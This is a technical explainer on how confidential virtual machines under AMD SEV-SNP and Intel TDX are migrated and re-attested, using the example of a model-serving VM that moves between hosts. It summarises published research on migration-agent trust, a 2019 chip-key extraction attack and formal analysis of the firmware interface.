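# Live migration, snapshotting and re-attestation of confidential virtual machines

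## What an attestation report says about a machine, and what a move changes

A virtual machine (VM) is a computer that exists in software. Cloud companies run many VMs on one physical server, called the host, and control them with a program called the hypervisor. An ordinary hypervisor can read and change everything inside its VMs, so whoever rents one has to trust the cloud company and its staff, and is exposed to anyone who breaks into the host. Confidential VMs are designed to remove that need for trust. The processor encrypts the VM's memory and keeps the hypervisor out of the memory and the processor state. AMD's version is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Intel's is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), which calls the protected VM a trust domain, or TD.

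The vendors generally acknowledge that the protection has limits. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by Google and Intel, lists the attackers that TDX has to withstand: the hypervisor, the host's operating system and BIOS, and other VMs on the same server, including trust domains. TDX does not aim to guarantee availability, since a hypervisor can always starve a VM of memory or processor time. SEV-SNP has a similar threat model. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) notes that earlier generations of AMD's technology assumed a hypervisor that might have bugs but was not malicious, whereas SEV-SNP assumes one that may tamper with page tables, inject events and give the VM false information about the system.

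Customers still have to trust the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. On an AMD server, it includes the chip with its built-in security processor, the microcode, a bootloader, the security processor's own small operating system, and the SNP firmware that manages confidential VMs. On an Intel server, it includes the processor, the loaders that start the protected software, and the TDX module, which manages trust domains and isolates them from the hypervisor. The firmware and software carry security version numbers (SVNs), which go up when the vendor fixes a security flaw. A low SVN therefore often means that the host still has flaws the vendor has fixed in newer versions.

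### From the launch measurement to a released secret

The untrusted hypervisor also loads the VM, so it could load something other than what the customer sent. A launch measurement, described in AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), makes this detectable. When the hypervisor announces a launch, the firmware starts a running hash, a short fingerprint of data. The hypervisor then hands over the initial memory contents piece by piece, and the firmware adds each piece to the hash. When the hypervisor declares the launch finished, the firmware closes the hash and stores the result. If the hypervisor has altered one byte of the measured image, the resulting hash will be different.

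The measurement covers what was in memory at the start and nothing later. Files that the VM reads from disk, programs that it downloads and data that it computes all fall outside it, unless the measured software checks them itself. (TDX also has registers that software inside the trust domain can extend with measurements of its own while it runs.)

To prove any of this to an outsider, the VM requests an attestation report from the firmware, which is a signed statement describing the VM's initial state and its platform. The VM can request reports at any time. Each report contains the launch measurement and a policy that the customer sets at launch and nobody can change afterwards. The policy determines, for instance, whether the host may use debugging functions on the VM. The report also describes the platform, giving an identifier for the individual chip, the processor's family and model,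 a few settings such as whether simultaneous multithreading is on, and the SVNs of the TCB.

The report lists those SVNs four times, and the values can differ. An operator can install new SNP firmware provisionally, while VMs are running, and go back to the old version if something breaks, so AMD distinguishes the current version from the committed one, which the operator has settled on. The hypervisor chooses a third, the reported version, which is used to derive the signing key. It may be older than the installed firmware, to give customers time to fetch new certificates, but the firmware never allows it to be newer. The fourth is the version that was current when the VM was launched on the host or imported to it.

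On AMD processors, the signing key normally belongs to one chip. The firmware derives it from secrets unique to that chip and from the TCB version, so a report signed under old firmware can't pass for one signed under new firmware. A cloud provider can instead load a key that AMD issues to the provider, but then the signature alone doesn't identify the chip. On Intel processors, the processor first makes a report that only the same machine can verify, and a separate protected program converts it into a quote, which can be verified remotely.

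The relying party is whoever checks a report before trusting the VM. For a company that serves a language model from a rented server, it might be a key server holding the key to the model's weights, the learned numbers that give the model its value. Typically, a program inside the VM generates a key pair and requests a report, placing a hash of the public key in a 512-bit field that AMD leaves free for the VM's own data. The relying party checks the signature, following the certificates up to AMD's root key. It then compares the launch measurement with the value it expects for its own software image, reads the policy, and compares the SVNs with its minimum. The SVN check lets it reject a host with unpatched firmware, as Paradžik and colleagues note. If every check passes, the relying party encrypts the weights key to the VM's public key and sends it.

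According to Swidowski and colleagues, an environment counts as trustworthy only once the customer has confirmed that it meets the customer's own security policy, even if an outside service does the checking. That confirmation applies to a single moment. AMD's report has no timestamp or expiry date. A relying party can make sure that a report is fresh by sending a random number for the VM to include, but once it has sent the secret, it cannot take it back.

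### How hypervisors move ordinary VMs

Cloud operators move VMs while they run mainly to maintain servers without interrupting customers. A firmware update that needs a reboot, or a memory module that is starting to fail, would otherwise take down every VM on the host. Swidowski and colleagues list the operator's reasons as upgrading software, replacing hardware and patching firmware without breaking the service levels customers have paid for. Operators also move VMs off crowded hosts to balance load.

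Clark, Fraser and colleagues described the standard method in *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (2005), having built it for the open-source hypervisor Xen. The method moves a VM from host A to host B. Host B first reserves room for the VM. The hypervisor on A then copies all of the VM's memory across, page by page, while the VM keeps running. The VM keeps changing pages that have already been copied, so a second round copies the pages that changed during the first, a third copies those that changed during the second, and so on.

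The rounds of copying could go on forever, because most programs rewrite some pages faster than the network can carry them. Clark and colleagues named these pages the writable working set, and there is no point in repeatedly resending them while the VM runs. So the method limits the number of rounds, then suspends the VM, sends the remaining pages and the processor state, and redirects network traffic to host B. Host B confirms that it has a complete copy, host A discards the original, and the VM resumes on B with its network connections intact.

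The pause was 60 milliseconds for a Quake 3 game server and 210 milliseconds for a web-server benchmark. Stopping the VM and copying everything would be easier, but the outage would grow with the size of the memory. Copying 256 gigabytes over a link of 25 gigabits per second takes about 80 seconds. A third approach, post-copy, starts the VM on B almost at once and fetches missing pages when the VM accesses them. Clark and colleagues rejected it as the main method because the VM runs slowly until enough pages have arrived and keeps depending on host A in the meantime.

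In the 2005 design, hosts A and B each hold a complete, suspended copy of the VM just before the handover. A's copy remains the primary until A acknowledges B's confirmation, so a failure partway through never loses the VM. Keeping both copies was purely a safety feature at the time, because everyone involved trusted both hypervisors to run only one of them.

### Why a confidential VM cannot move the same way

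In an ordinary migration, the hypervisor is part of the VM's TCB. It has full access to memory and processor state, and the two hypervisors authenticate each other and set up the secure channel between them, as Swidowski and colleagues describe. Without that access, the hypervisor on A cannot read the pages it is supposed to copy, so the migration fails at the first step.

Copying the encrypted pages unchanged doesn't help either. Each host encrypts the VM's memory under its own key, so pages encrypted on A would decrypt to noise on B. AMD lists the memory encryption key among the few items of VM state that do not migrate, and under Intel TDX the destination generates a fresh key for the arriving trust domain. A component that the customer trusts has to decrypt the memory on A, protect it in transit under a key that the hypervisors don't have, and re-encrypt it under B's key on arrival.

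An ordinary hypervisor chooses where a VM moves and decides whether the old copy stops running. A confidential VM can't leave either decision to the hypervisor, even if its memory can be moved securely. A malicious hypervisor could choose a host whose firmware has a known vulnerability, so SEV-SNP relies on a migration agent, a separate protected VM, for the choice of destination. TDX relies on a trust domain (TD) with a similar role, called a Migration TD. A malicious hypervisor could also resume both copies, so Swidowski and colleagues state a requirement for TDX that only one instance of the migrating TD may run at any time.

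### Cold migration, snapshots, clones and rollback

Live migration differs from related methods mostly in timing. In cold migration, the VM stays suspended for the whole transfer. Intel distinguishes the two by their effect on network connections. A live migration typically pauses the VM for less than the timeout of TCP, the protocol under most internet traffic, so connections survive, while the pause in a cold migration is typically longer than the timeout and may break them. Both kinds require the source and destination hosts to be running at the same time.

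A snapshot is a stored copy of the VM's memory and processor state. Somebody can resume the VM from it later, even long after the original host has gone. A clone is a second running copy made from the same state. Rollback means returning a VM, or its disk, to an earlier state.

A single stored snapshot can cause both rollback and cloning. Resuming it once after the original host has crashed returns the VM to its state at the time of the snapshot and discards any later changes, which is a small rollback. Resuming it twice creates two clones with the same private keys in memory. A completed migration should leave only one VM, with an unbroken history.

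### An example: host A at 09:00, host B at 11:00

Suppose a company serves a language model from a confidential VM under SEV-SNP. At 09:00, on host A, the VM obtains an attestation report. The company's key server checks the report and sends the VM the decryption key for the model's weights. The VM decrypts the weights and starts answering requests. The cloud operator later live-migrates the VM, and from 11:00 it runs on host B. The key server still has the 09:00 report on file, and its signature is still valid.

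| In the 09:00 report | At 11:00, on host B |
|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Still holds: the VM started from the same software, and the value moves with it |
| Launch policy | Still holds: it moves with the VM, and B's firmware enforces it |
| Identity keys of the VM's owner, where the launch used them | Still hold |
| Public key in the free data field | Still holds: the private key moved along with the memory |
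| Chip identifier | Wrong: this is host A's chip |
| Processor model | Need not hold |
| Firmware and microcode versions | Need not hold |
| Platform settings, such as multithreading | Need not hold, except where the policy demands them |
| Identifier of the report's VM instance | Need not hold: the ordinary import on B generates a new one |

Most of the rows that still hold describe past events. The launch measurement is as true at 11:00 as it was at 09:00 because it describes how the VM started. Staying on host A would not have made it better evidence of what the VM is doing now.

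The move weakens the evidence about firmware most. The operator can also replace SNP firmware under a running VM on host A, but there AMD allows a rollback only from a provisional version to the last committed one. No such limit applies between two hosts. The policy that travels with the VM sets a minimum version for the firmware's interface, which helps somewhat, but it sets no minimum for the microcode or the bootloader. Host B may well be more up to date, perhaps because the operator patched it first and is now emptying host A to patch that too. It may also be months behind, and the 09:00 report would look the same in either case.

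The report does not include the machine's physical location. A relying party could infer it only by knowing where the chip with the reported identifier was, and a host can mask that identifier with zeroes. If the company has promised its customers that the model stays in a particular building, the 09:00 report is not evidence that it is still there. The weights key is now in host B's memory, but the key server has not yet received a report from host B.

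## AMD's designs: from firmware checks to migration agents

The key server in the example can't approve or reject host B, because the weights key moves with the VM. In AMD's first design, the source host's security processor did this using a check built into its firmware. In SEV-SNP, a migration agent applies rules that its developers choose.

### How the first SEV moved a VM

AMD presented the original SEV in 2016, and its first-generation EPYC server processors, codenamed Naples, supported it. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) describes how SEV moved a VM from one host to another.

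The procedure relied on a chain of keys. Every processor had a chip key, which the firmware derived from a secret in the chip's fuses, and AMD published a certificate for the public half. The firmware used the chip key to sign a platform key, and the platform key to sign an exchange key. Exchange keys let two parties agree on a shared secret over a connection that others can read. The firmware on one host could check that an exchange key came from a genuine AMD security processor by following the signatures up to AMD's root key.

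To start a migration, the source hypervisor collected the destination's certificates, fetched AMD's certificate for the destination chip, and passed the whole chain to its own security processor. If the chain was valid, the source firmware used the exchange keys to agree with the destination firmware on a secret that neither hypervisor had access to. The source firmware then generated transport keys, encrypted them under keys derived from the secret, and used them to encrypt the VM's memory. The hypervisors transferred the encrypted pages. The destination firmware recovered the transport keys, decrypted the pages, and encrypted them again under a new memory key.

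The VM's owner had little control over where it could migrate. The launch policy could forbid export or set a minimum version of the SEV interface for the destination. Otherwise, the source firmware accepted any host with a valid certificate chain, so every VM that was allowed to migrate depended on AMD's chip keys staying secret on every SEV processor.

### The 2019 migration attack

Buhren and colleagues found a flaw in how the security processor's operating system verified signatures. By altering the server's boot firmware image, they got the security processor to run SEV firmware they had modified. This firmware could read and write the security processor's private memory, and they used it to extract the chip keys of three EPYC processors. They confirmed the keys were correct by signing with them and verifying the signatures against AMD's certificates.

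In Buhren and colleagues' migration scenario, the attacker could be a system administrator at an otherwise honest cloud company, with access to the management interface of the host that runs the victim's VM. The attack works even if the host's firmware is fully patched and the VM has no flaws. The attacker needs only the ability to start a migration, a launch policy that permits it, and one chip key from any SEV processor. The researchers considered a permissive policy likely because customers want the availability that migration provides.

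The attacker generates a platform key and an exchange key, signs them with the stolen chip key, and asks the source host to migrate the VM to the owner of those keys. The source firmware, working as designed, finds a valid chain up to AMD's root key, encrypts the transport keys for the attacker's exchange key, and exports the VM's memory. The attacker can then unwrap the transport keys and decrypt the memory without needing a destination host. With the VM in the example, the attacker would get the model's weights, the key to them, and any user requests in memory at the time.

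Buhren and colleagues demonstrated the key extraction but did not report a complete run of the migration attack. The omission hardly weakens their result, because the rest of the attack uses documented commands. The stolen key also allowed a cloud company to fake SEV when launching a VM on hardware that did not support it.

AMD had already patched the signature flaw, but the patch didn't stop the attack. Anyone with control of a server could reinstall the flawed firmware, which still carried a valid AMD signature. The code that checks this signature at boot is in read-only memory, where AMD cannot update it. AMD told the researchers that it could block the old firmware by changing the fuse configuration to revoke the signing key. The researchers looked at ten firmware images from five motherboard vendors and found no sign that AMD had revoked the key.

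Revocation would also have come too late for keys that attackers had already extracted. The chip key depended only on the secret in the fuses, so it never changed, even when the firmware was updated. A source host could not tell whether a key was being used by patched firmware or by someone who had already stolen it. The minimum interface version in the launch policy did not help either, because modified firmware could report any version.

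Buhren and colleagues proposed fixing this by tying the chip key to the firmware version. The boot code would use a one-way function to combine the fuse secret with the version of the security processor's operating system. The operating system would combine the result with the SEV firmware's version, and the SEV firmware would derive its key from that. No component would have access to the previous stage's secret, so flawed firmware could leak only the key for its own version. The source firmware would then compare the versions in the destination's certificate with the minimum versions chosen by the VM's owner.

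SEV-SNP's chip-specific signing key follows the same principle. According to AMD, firmware can compute the key for its own TCB version and for earlier ones, but not for later ones. A key stolen through an old flaw therefore lets the thief pose only as a host with old firmware. This protects a migrating VM only if it isn't sent to such a host, and SEV-SNP leaves that decision to the migration agent.

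### Binding an agent at launch

A migration agent is itself a confidential VM. It can manage many other VMs, but each VM can have only one agent, which the hypervisor must bind to it at the start of the VM's launch. A bit in the owner's launch policy allows or forbids this binding.

For every VM, the firmware keeps an encrypted record that AMD calls the guest context. It contains the VM's keys, launch policy and launch measurement, and the hypervisor cannot read or modify it. When the hypervisor binds an agent, the firmware stores the agent's report ID in this record. The report ID is a 256-bit number that identifies one instance of a VM in its attestation reports.

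During the launch, the agent also supplies a root key for the VM. The VM can later request more keys from the firmware, for example to encrypt files on its disk, and specify whether the firmware derives them from the chip's signing key or from the root key. Host B cannot reproduce keys derived from the signing key of host A's chip, so those keys are useless after a migration. The root key moves with the VM, so host B can derive the same keys from it as host A did. However, the agent generated the root key, so it could also derive these keys if it obtained the other inputs.

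### Exporting and rebuilding the VM

To move the VM without the VM's help, the hypervisor first swaps out all of the VM's memory. The firmware encrypts each page under the VM's offline encryption key, which it keeps in the guest context, and returns the encrypted page to the hypervisor. It also produces a 64-byte metadata entry containing the page's address in the VM's memory, its size and access permissions, and an authentication tag, a checksum that nobody can forge without the key.

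The metadata entries fill pages of memory, which the hypervisor swaps out in the same way, producing more entries. A VM with 256 gigabytes of memory, divided into 2-megabyte pages, has 131,072 pages. With 64 entries to a 4-kilobyte page, their metadata fills 2,048 pages. The entries for those 2,048 pages fill 32 pages, and the entries for those 32 fit on one page. The firmware can store the entry for that last page in the guest context. This one entry protects all of the VM's memory, because a tag will not match if the hypervisor later changes any page or substitutes an older copy.

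The hypervisor then sends the agent a request to export the VM. The agent sends a request to the firmware, which compares the agent's report ID with the one in the guest context and rejects the request if they differ. If they match, the firmware sends the agent the guest context, encrypted so that only the agent can read it, and marks the VM as unable to run on the source host.

After the export, the hypervisor holds most of the VM in a form it cannot read, and the agent holds a record of less than a kilobyte that contains the key. The record does not include host A's memory encryption key or the identity of A's agent.

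At the destination, the hypervisor creates an empty guest context and asks the local agent to import the VM. The firmware copies in the record, replaces the old agent's identity with the new agent's, and gives the VM a new report ID. The hypervisor swaps the pages back in, and the firmware checks them against their metadata. Once the pages are back under host B's memory encryption, the VM can continue.

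This procedure lacks the repeated rounds of copying that Clark and colleagues used to keep the pause short. Swapping out a page removes it from the VM, so the hypervisor cannot send a page while the VM is still using it. The hypervisor could start with pages that the VM rarely uses, but by the time of the export the VM has no memory left to run in. For a large VM, this looks closer to cold migration than live migration.

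### What the agent has to decide

AMD makes the agent responsible for enforcing the VM's migration policy but does not define the policy's contents. It also leaves the network transfer unspecified and asks only that the agent send the guest context to a "trusted location", such as an agent on another machine. Whoever writes the agent therefore has to decide which firmware versions are acceptable, how to verify the agent at the other end, how to protect the connection, and whether a VM may leave a particular building or country. They also have to prevent anyone from importing the same state twice.

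A malicious or flawed agent can do a great deal of damage. It receives the offline encryption key, so together with the hypervisor it can decrypt all of the VM's memory. It also receives the keys that protect messages between the VM and the firmware. If the VM uses AMD's protected clock, the agent adjusts the clock offset on export and import to account for the difference between the two hosts' counters, so it could give the VM the wrong time.

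An agent could also alter the guest context. AMD mentions this possibility only for one flag, which prevents the VM from using the chip's signing key. But the import checks that AMD lists cover only the destination page, the state of the VM and the presence of a valid root metadata entry, not the launch measurement or the policy in the incoming record. A malicious agent could apparently replace both, and host B's firmware would then sign reports that describe software the VM never started with.

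AMD therefore counts the agent as part of the VM's TCB and advises anyone who checks the VM's attestation report to check the agent's too. In the example, the key server should have checked both reports at 09:00. Even then, it would have had to rely on the agent on host A, which selects the agents it will work with on other hosts. The key server may have no information about those agents.

### What the formal analysis found

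Paradžik and colleagues examined whether a malicious hypervisor could misuse the SEV-SNP interface by giving valid commands in an unexpected order. They modeled the interface in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can also prove that a model has none. In their model, the cryptography is unbreakable. The adversary controls the hypervisor and the network, can launch any number of VMs, and can delay, replay or drop messages. In many scenarios, it can also steal keys.

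The model has 43 rules, which cover launches, attestation, key derivation, page swapping and migration through agents. It puts no limit on the number of hosts or VMs, but each VM can migrate at most twice. Paradžik and colleagues left out firmware updates and the variant in which the VM helps with its own migration. They also assumed a secure channel between agents, which AMD requires but does not describe.

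Tamarin checked 114 properties in about six hours of computing time. Many of these only test that the model works or help Tamarin with other proofs. The other 42 concern security, and Tamarin proved all but five of them. The proofs cover the secrecy of all the keys in the model. They also show that the VM and the firmware never encrypt two different messages with the same key and counter value, since such reuse would let an attacker recover the contents. Proving this took a lot of work because the hypervisor can swap the VM out and back in at any moment, and the message counters have to stay in step.

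Paradžik and colleagues removed two safeguards to see whether they mattered. Without the check of the authentication tag when a VM is swapped back in, the adversary could return the VM to an older state, and a key and counter value would repeat. The same happened when they let the adversary replay messages between agents, and it could then obtain the key that protects the VM's communication with the firmware. The channel between agents must therefore reject replayed messages as well as keep the guest context secret, but agent developers would not learn this from AMD's specification.

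The five failures occur only when the launch policy allows migration, and they share a cause. The key for messages between the VM and the firmware is in both the VM's memory and the guest context, so both copies move to the new host. Because the messages also do not identify a platform, the new host's firmware will accept a message that the VM wrote on the old host.

Suppose the VM, while on host A, requests an attestation report. The hypervisor delays the request, has the VM migrated to host B, and delivers the request there. B's firmware produces a genuine report with B's chip identifier and firmware versions. The relying party wrongly concludes that the VM was on B when it requested the report. The other failures are variations in which a request or reply, for either a report or a derived key, crosses from one host to another.

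On their own, these failures look fairly minor, since the VM is on host B by the time B's firmware signs the report. Tamarin also proved weaker versions of all five properties. For the report, the weaker version guarantees that the VM requested it on some platform, though not necessarily the one named. Paradžik and colleagues do not claim that the failures harm deployed systems. They considered replacing the message key after every migration, but the firmware would then have to alter the VM's memory on import, and they did not see how to do this without restarting the VM.

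A simpler attack works without delaying messages if the migration agent's rules are lax. The cloud company runs the VM on a host with vulnerable firmware, migrates it to a patched host shortly before the VM requests a report, and moves it back afterwards. Every report is genuine and shows up-to-date firmware, even though the VM spends nearly all its time on the vulnerable host. Fixing the five failures would not prevent this attack.

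The agent could prevent this attack by moving a VM only between hosts with the same TCB version. Paradžik and colleagues added this rule to their model and used Tamarin to prove that it made the attack impossible there. A practical agent would more likely accept equal or newer versions. The researchers asked AMD to specify the policy that an agent should enforce, and to state how little the chip identifier and firmware version in a report guarantee once migration is allowed. They also suggested that reports describe the set of platforms on which a VM may run. AMD's January 2025 revision, published after the analysis, still does not define the policy.

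Nobody has confirmed that these attacks work on real hardware. Paradžik and colleagues did not try, because no open-source hypervisor could migrate a VM under SEV-SNP at the time.

### Letting the VM move its own memory

Trusted code inside the VM can read the VM's memory directly, so it can encrypt and send the pages while the rest of the VM keeps running. AMD calls this guest-assisted migration and supports it mainly to make transfers faster.

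The initial software of the VM then includes a small migration image, which the firmware measures separately at launch. To begin a migration, the destination hypervisor launches a new VM that contains only this image. The firmware there checks that the new VM's image matches the measurement in the record before it accepts the guest context from the source host. The code that receives the memory is therefore the same code that the owner launched on the source host.

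The source VM has to stay runnable after the export so that it can send its memory. This removes a safeguard, because the firmware no longer stops the source copy as it does in a migration without the VM's help. AMD instead expects the migration image to stop the source VM when the transfer is complete.

AMD's specification is inconsistent about whether such a VM needs an agent. Its overview rules out exporting a VM that started without one. But the detailed rules allow the VM to export itself if the request comes from its most privileged software, and they define a separate message for rebuilding it without an agent at the destination. The detailed rules are probably correct, since that message would otherwise have no purpose.

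AMD's developers have planned a fuller version of the idea around a secure VM service module. SEV-SNP can divide a VM into four privilege levels, and the module runs at the highest, with more privilege than the VM's own operating system. The firmware includes the module in the launch measurement. *Confidential Guest Services with Secure VM Service Module on SEV-SNP* (KVM Forum, 2022) describes a design that starts with a copy of the module on the destination host. The source uses the destination's attestation report to negotiate a transport key. The hypervisor then has the source module encrypt pages with this key and the destination module decrypt them.

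When the source module sends a page, it makes the page read-only for the operating system. Any later attempt to write to the page can then be detected, so the hypervisor can have the new version sent. This restores the repeated copying of ordinary live migration. At the end, the source VM stops and the destination VM starts.

The module also changes whom the relying party has to trust. If the module's code contains the rules for acceptable destinations, the launch measurement covers them, so the relying party doesn't have to check a separate agent. It still has to know what those rules are.

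### Mirror VMs and shadow processors

The module needs processor time during a migration, but the VM's virtual processors are busy with the customer's work. In the 2024 AMD presentation *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM*, Gupta compares two ways to provide that time.

A mirror VM is a temporary second VM that shares the memory and encryption key of the first and runs only the service module. The hypervisor creates the mirror VM's first virtual processor when the migration starts and can add more to speed up the transfer. The host tracks which pages have changed, and the module encrypts them. Because the mirror VM is separate, a cloud company can account for the cost of migration separately.

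Linux did not support this in 2024. It keeps the private memory of confidential VMs in a structure called guest_memfd, which belongs to exactly one VM, so a mirror VM could not share it. Gupta pointed to a proposed set of kernel changes and asked other developers for advice. Any solution would also have to work with post-copy migration.

The alternative is to give the original VM extra virtual processors, called shadow processors, used only for migration. This avoids having to share memory between two VMs. But the hypervisor has to add the shadow processors at the highest privilege level while the VM is running, and their identifiers must not collide with those of the VM's normal processors. Gupta listed the code for running migration work on shadow processors as finished, but support for separate identifiers as still to be done.

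Both approaches also need code to attest the destination, exchange keys, transfer the processor state, protect the data from tampering and validate the result. Gupta wanted Linux to offer common interfaces for these tasks so that other vendors' confidential VMs could use them too.

### What Linux supported by late 2026

On Linux, a part of the kernel called KVM runs the VMs, and a program called QEMU usually sets them up and manages migrations. In the Linux 6.17 kernel documentation, *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* lists a full set of KVM commands for sending and receiving VMs under the original SEV. For SEV-SNP, it lists three commands, all for launching a VM.

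Those launch commands support neither of AMD's routes. The first command accepts a launch policy and some settings for the VM's operating system, but has no field for QEMU to specify a migration agent. QEMU also cannot mark pages as part of a migration image in the command that loads the initial memory.

QEMU is no further along. In September 2026, the live migration and snapshot sections of its documentation page *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* each contained only the word "TODO". The default SEV-SNP launch policy listed on that page, 0x30000, also leaves the migration agent bit off.

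AMD's firmware interface is well ahead of this software. Revision 1.57 of the specification, from January 2025, defines the messages for agents and for guest-assisted migration, and lets the hypervisor check which of them the installed firmware supports. AMD also revised the service module's interface in *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (March 2026), but a new revision is not evidence that the module can migrate a VM.

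An operator who relies on the documented features of KVM and QEMU has no supported way to move a running VM under SEV-SNP. Documentation sometimes lags behind code, however, and a cloud company with its own hypervisor could have written the missing parts privately. Without them, an operator who wanted to empty host A would have to shut down the VM in the example and start it again on host B. The key server would then receive a report from B before it released the weights key.

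## How Intel TDX moves a running trust domain

Unlike AMD's firmware, Intel's TDX module supports the usual repeated copying without help from the VM. It encrypts copies of the pages while the trust domain (TD) runs on host A, and tracks which pages change afterwards. Intel (2025) describes the procedure in *TDX Module Architecture Specification: TD Migration*.

Suppose the company in the example runs its model server in a TD with 256 gigabytes of memory. Shortly before 11:00, the cloud operator starts moving the TD from host A to host B.

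### Who does what

The hypervisors on the two hosts decide when the migration starts, reserve memory, call the TDX module's functions and carry the data across the network. The customer doesn't have to trust them with this, because they only handle private data in encrypted form. The TDX module on each host encrypts and decrypts the data, and rejects calls that would break the migration's rules.

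Each host also runs a Migration TD (MigTD), which checks the other host against a migration policy and passes on the encryption keys for the session. One MigTD can serve several TDs. It doesn't handle the bulk data, so it only needs to run until the keys are in place.

The software in a migrating TD does not take part in the migration and usually cannot tell that the TD has moved. One exception is when the TD moves after obtaining a local attestation report but before host A has converted it into a quote. Host B cannot verify that report, so the software has to request a new one.

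A TD also shares some memory with the hypervisor, for example to exchange network data. TDX does not protect this memory, and the hypervisor copies it as it would for an ordinary VM.

### Preparing both hosts

Some of the preparation happens when the TD first launches on host A. The hypervisor must set an attribute that makes the TD migratable, and this attribute appears in the TD's attestation reports. Before it finalizes the launch measurement, the hypervisor must also bind a MigTD to the TD or register which MigTD it will bind later. An operator therefore can't migrate a TD that launched without these settings.

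A TD keeps the same set of processor features when it moves, so host B must support all of them. In a data center with several generations of processors, the hypervisor should offer the TD only features that every host it might later move to has.

On host B, the hypervisor creates an empty TD as a template for the arriving one. The template has the control structures where the TDX module keeps its records, but no settings, memory contents or virtual processors. The hypervisor skips the normal initialization because the settings will come from host A. It then binds host B's MigTD to the template.

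The template also gets a new memory encryption key. Host A's key can't move because no software, not even the TDX module, can read it from the encryption engines in the memory controllers. The two modules therefore need separate session keys to protect the pages in transit.

### Exchanging the session keys

The two MigTDs set up a secure connection, typically after verifying each other's quotes, and evaluate the migration policy. They then exchange two 256-bit AES-GCM session keys, one for each direction. AES-GCM encrypts data and produces an authentication tag.

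Host A's module generates the forward key at random. The MigTD on host A reads the key from the TD's metadata and sends it to the MigTD on host B, which writes it into the template's metadata. Host A's module can then encrypt data that host B's module can decrypt. Host B's module generates the backward key, which the MigTDs transfer to host A in the same way. Host B's module uses this key for messages to host A, in particular for the abort token, which cancels a migration at a late stage.

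Separate keys also stop the two modules from encrypting different messages with the same key and starting value. Paradžik and colleagues checked for this kind of reuse in SEV-SNP. TDX builds the 96-bit starting value from a 64-bit counter, a 16-bit stream number and 16 zero bits. The counters in both directions start at 1, so two modules sharing one key would soon produce the same starting value. The module also increments the counter before each use, so a failed export never leads to a starting value being reused.

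Every time the MigTD reads the encryption key, the module generates a new one. Intel warns that a MigTD must never send the same key to more than one peer. If it did, hosts B and C could both decrypt the data and accept the permission to start the TD, and the model server could end up running on both.

The rule that only one copy may run therefore depends on both the MigTD and Intel's module. Because the MigTD handles both session keys, a malicious one could also decrypt all the memory that moved if it worked with a hypervisor that recorded the encrypted data. Customers have to count the MigTD as part of the TCB, as they do AMD's migration agent.

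The MigTDs also select a version of the migration protocol that both TDX modules support. A trust domain can therefore migrate between hosts with different module versions, since a newer module may still be able to export in an older format.

### Sending the settings and the first copy of memory

The session starts by sending the settings that were fixed at launch, including the TD's attributes, processor features and launch measurement. Some of these settings control how memory migrates, so they have to arrive before any memory does. The module sends them as a list of fields instead of copying its internal records, because the layout of those records may differ between versions.

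Host B's module checks that it can support these settings. If a check fails, the module puts the new TD into a failed state, and the hypervisor can only delete it. The migration is secure only if the import code works correctly, and Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw in that code.

All protected data travels in migration bundles. A bundle consists of encrypted data and a short metadata record, which gives the type of data, its place in the sequence and an authentication tag. The hypervisor on host B can read the metadata, which it needs to choose the import function. The tag covers both the metadata and the data, so the hypervisor can't change either undetected.

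The hypervisor on host A then starts exporting memory while the model server keeps answering requests. One call can export up to 512 pages of 4 kilobytes each. The TD's 256 gigabytes contain about 67 million pages, so a single pass takes at least 131,072 calls. A long call could delay other work on the processor, so the module regularly checks whether an interrupt is waiting. If one is, the module saves its progress and returns, and the hypervisor calls it again with the same inputs.

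Host B's hypervisor builds new page tables, with the module's help, to map the TD's addresses to physical memory. The old tables do not move because host B has different physical memory free. Each exported page carries its address within the TD and its access permissions, and the authentication tag protects these as well. Without this protection, a malicious hypervisor could put genuine pages in the wrong places.

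### Finding the pages that changed

The model's weights stay the same while the server runs, so they only need to be copied once. The data for current requests changes constantly. The TDX module has to detect each change to a page it has already exported, and it can't rely on the hypervisor to report these changes.

With write-blocking export, the hypervisor first has the module make a group of pages read-only. Processor cores cache recent address translations, so a core might still have an old translation that permits writing. The hypervisor must clear these translations, and the module checks that it has done so before exporting the pages.

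If the TD tries to write to a blocked page, the processor interrupts it and hands control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor asks the module to unblock the page, and the TD continues. If the module has already exported the page, it marks the page as dirty, meaning host B has an outdated copy. The hypervisor must then block and export the page again.

The hypervisor decides when to resend a dirty page, but it can't leave host B with the old version, because the module counts dirty pages and blocks the final phase of the migration until the count is zero.

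The interruptions slow down a TD that writes to many pages. Non-blocking export avoids them by using a page-table bit that the processor sets on any write to a page. The module scans the table for pages with this bit set, clears the bit, marks those pages as modified and exports them once old address translations are gone. If the TD writes to a page again during or after the export, the processor sets the bit again, and a later scan finds the page.

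After the hypervisor pauses the TD, the module scans all of the TD's private memory once more to catch changes that the hypervisor might have left out of earlier scans. Non-blocking export is also the only method Intel supports for TDs with directly attached protected devices.

### Preventing old pages from replacing new ones

The hypervisor can divide the bundles among multiple migration streams to use several processor cores at once. The module numbers the bundles in each stream, so host B can enforce their order within it. The numbers don't order bundles across streams, which a malicious hypervisor could exploit.

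Suppose the hypervisor exports page 7 on stream 1. The model server then changes the page, and the hypervisor exports the new version on stream 2. Both bundles carry valid tags. If host B imported the bundle from stream 2 first, the old version could later overwrite the new one. Part of the TD's memory would then be out of date, which could, for example, restore access the server had just revoked.

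TDX prevents this by dividing the copying into epochs. A page can migrate only once in each epoch, so the hypervisor has to start a new epoch before it can resend page 7. Host A's module marks the boundary with an epoch token, which contains the total number of bundles exported so far. Host B's module uses this number to check that it has received every bundle from the previous epoch. It rejects bundles from older epochs once the new one starts.

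The old version of page 7 must therefore arrive before the new one, or the import fails. Epochs correspond roughly to the rounds of copying that Clark and colleagues used for ordinary VMs, which served only to shorten the pause. TDX also needs them to protect the TD from the hypervisor.

### Pausing the TD and handing it over

When only a few changed pages remain, the hypervisor on host A pauses the TD. The module checks that no virtual processors are running and then blocks further changes to the TD's memory and state. The hypervisor exports the remaining changed pages so that host B has the latest version of every page already sent.

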